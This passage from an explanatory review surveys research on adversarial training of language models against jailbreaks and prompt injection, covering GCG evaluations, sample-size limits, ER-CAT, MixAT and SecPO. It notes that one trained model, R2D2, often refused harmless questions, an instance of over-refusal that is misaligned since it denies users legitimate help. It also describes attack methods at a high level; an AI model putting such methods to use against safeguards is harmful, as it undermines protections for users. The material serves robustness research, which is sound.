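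These evaluations cover more of the adapted test than the FreeLB++ evaluations do. GCG uses gradients to search over real tokens, and the other attacks widen the range of prompts. The team also asked 40 harmless questions, phrased like the harmful ones, to check whether the models had learned to refuse everything. R2D2 often refused them, while CAT and CAPO refused much less often.

The main weakness is the sample size. To save computation, the team tested each attack on only 40 harmful requests. If an attack fails on all 40, its true success rate could still be as high as

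$$1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 7.2\%$$

with 95% confidence. That is too high for a service that receives many harmful requests, and the calculation covers only attacks of the kind tested. CAT also trains the model against producing particular harmful answers, and attacks such as GCG search for prompts that produce a chosen answer. A failed search could therefore mean that the model is robust, or that the attack was aiming for an answer the model had learned to avoid while others remained possible.

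*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* offers a mathematical reason for the carry-over. The 2026 paper studies simplified transformers that learn linear regression from examples in their input. It proves that an upper bound on their error under attack falls as the embedding perturbations used in training grow. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that larger perturbations helped under TextFooler, but a bound for such simple models is not a guarantee for a chat model. The theory also led to a modified method, ER-CAT, which balanced robustness and usefulness better than CAT in experiments.

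Other successors combine perturbed embeddings with real text. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which adds some text attacks to the training and takes about as long as CAT. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) also reports that such combinations improve robustness. If adding text attacks improves robustness for a similar training time, training on embedding perturbations alone probably fails to address some weaknesses.

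*SecPO* (2026) reports a less favourable result for prompt injection. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with six versions of embedding perturbation, varying where they applied it and how long they searched for it. They also trained a model on fixed text attacks, using the same data and objective. Injections succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time against the six embedding-trained models, compared with 1.8% against the text-trained model. The researchers therefore used text attacks for the rest of their experiments.

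This doesn't contradict Xhonneux and colleagues, who studied harmful requests and used different training objectives. But it shows why an embedding-trained model should be compared with a model trained on the same examples without perturbations, as well as with the original, untrained model. Otherwise, evaluators may credit the perturbations with robustness that came from the examples. All the success rates in *SecPO*'s comparison are low, and attacks redesigned for each model could change how the models rank.
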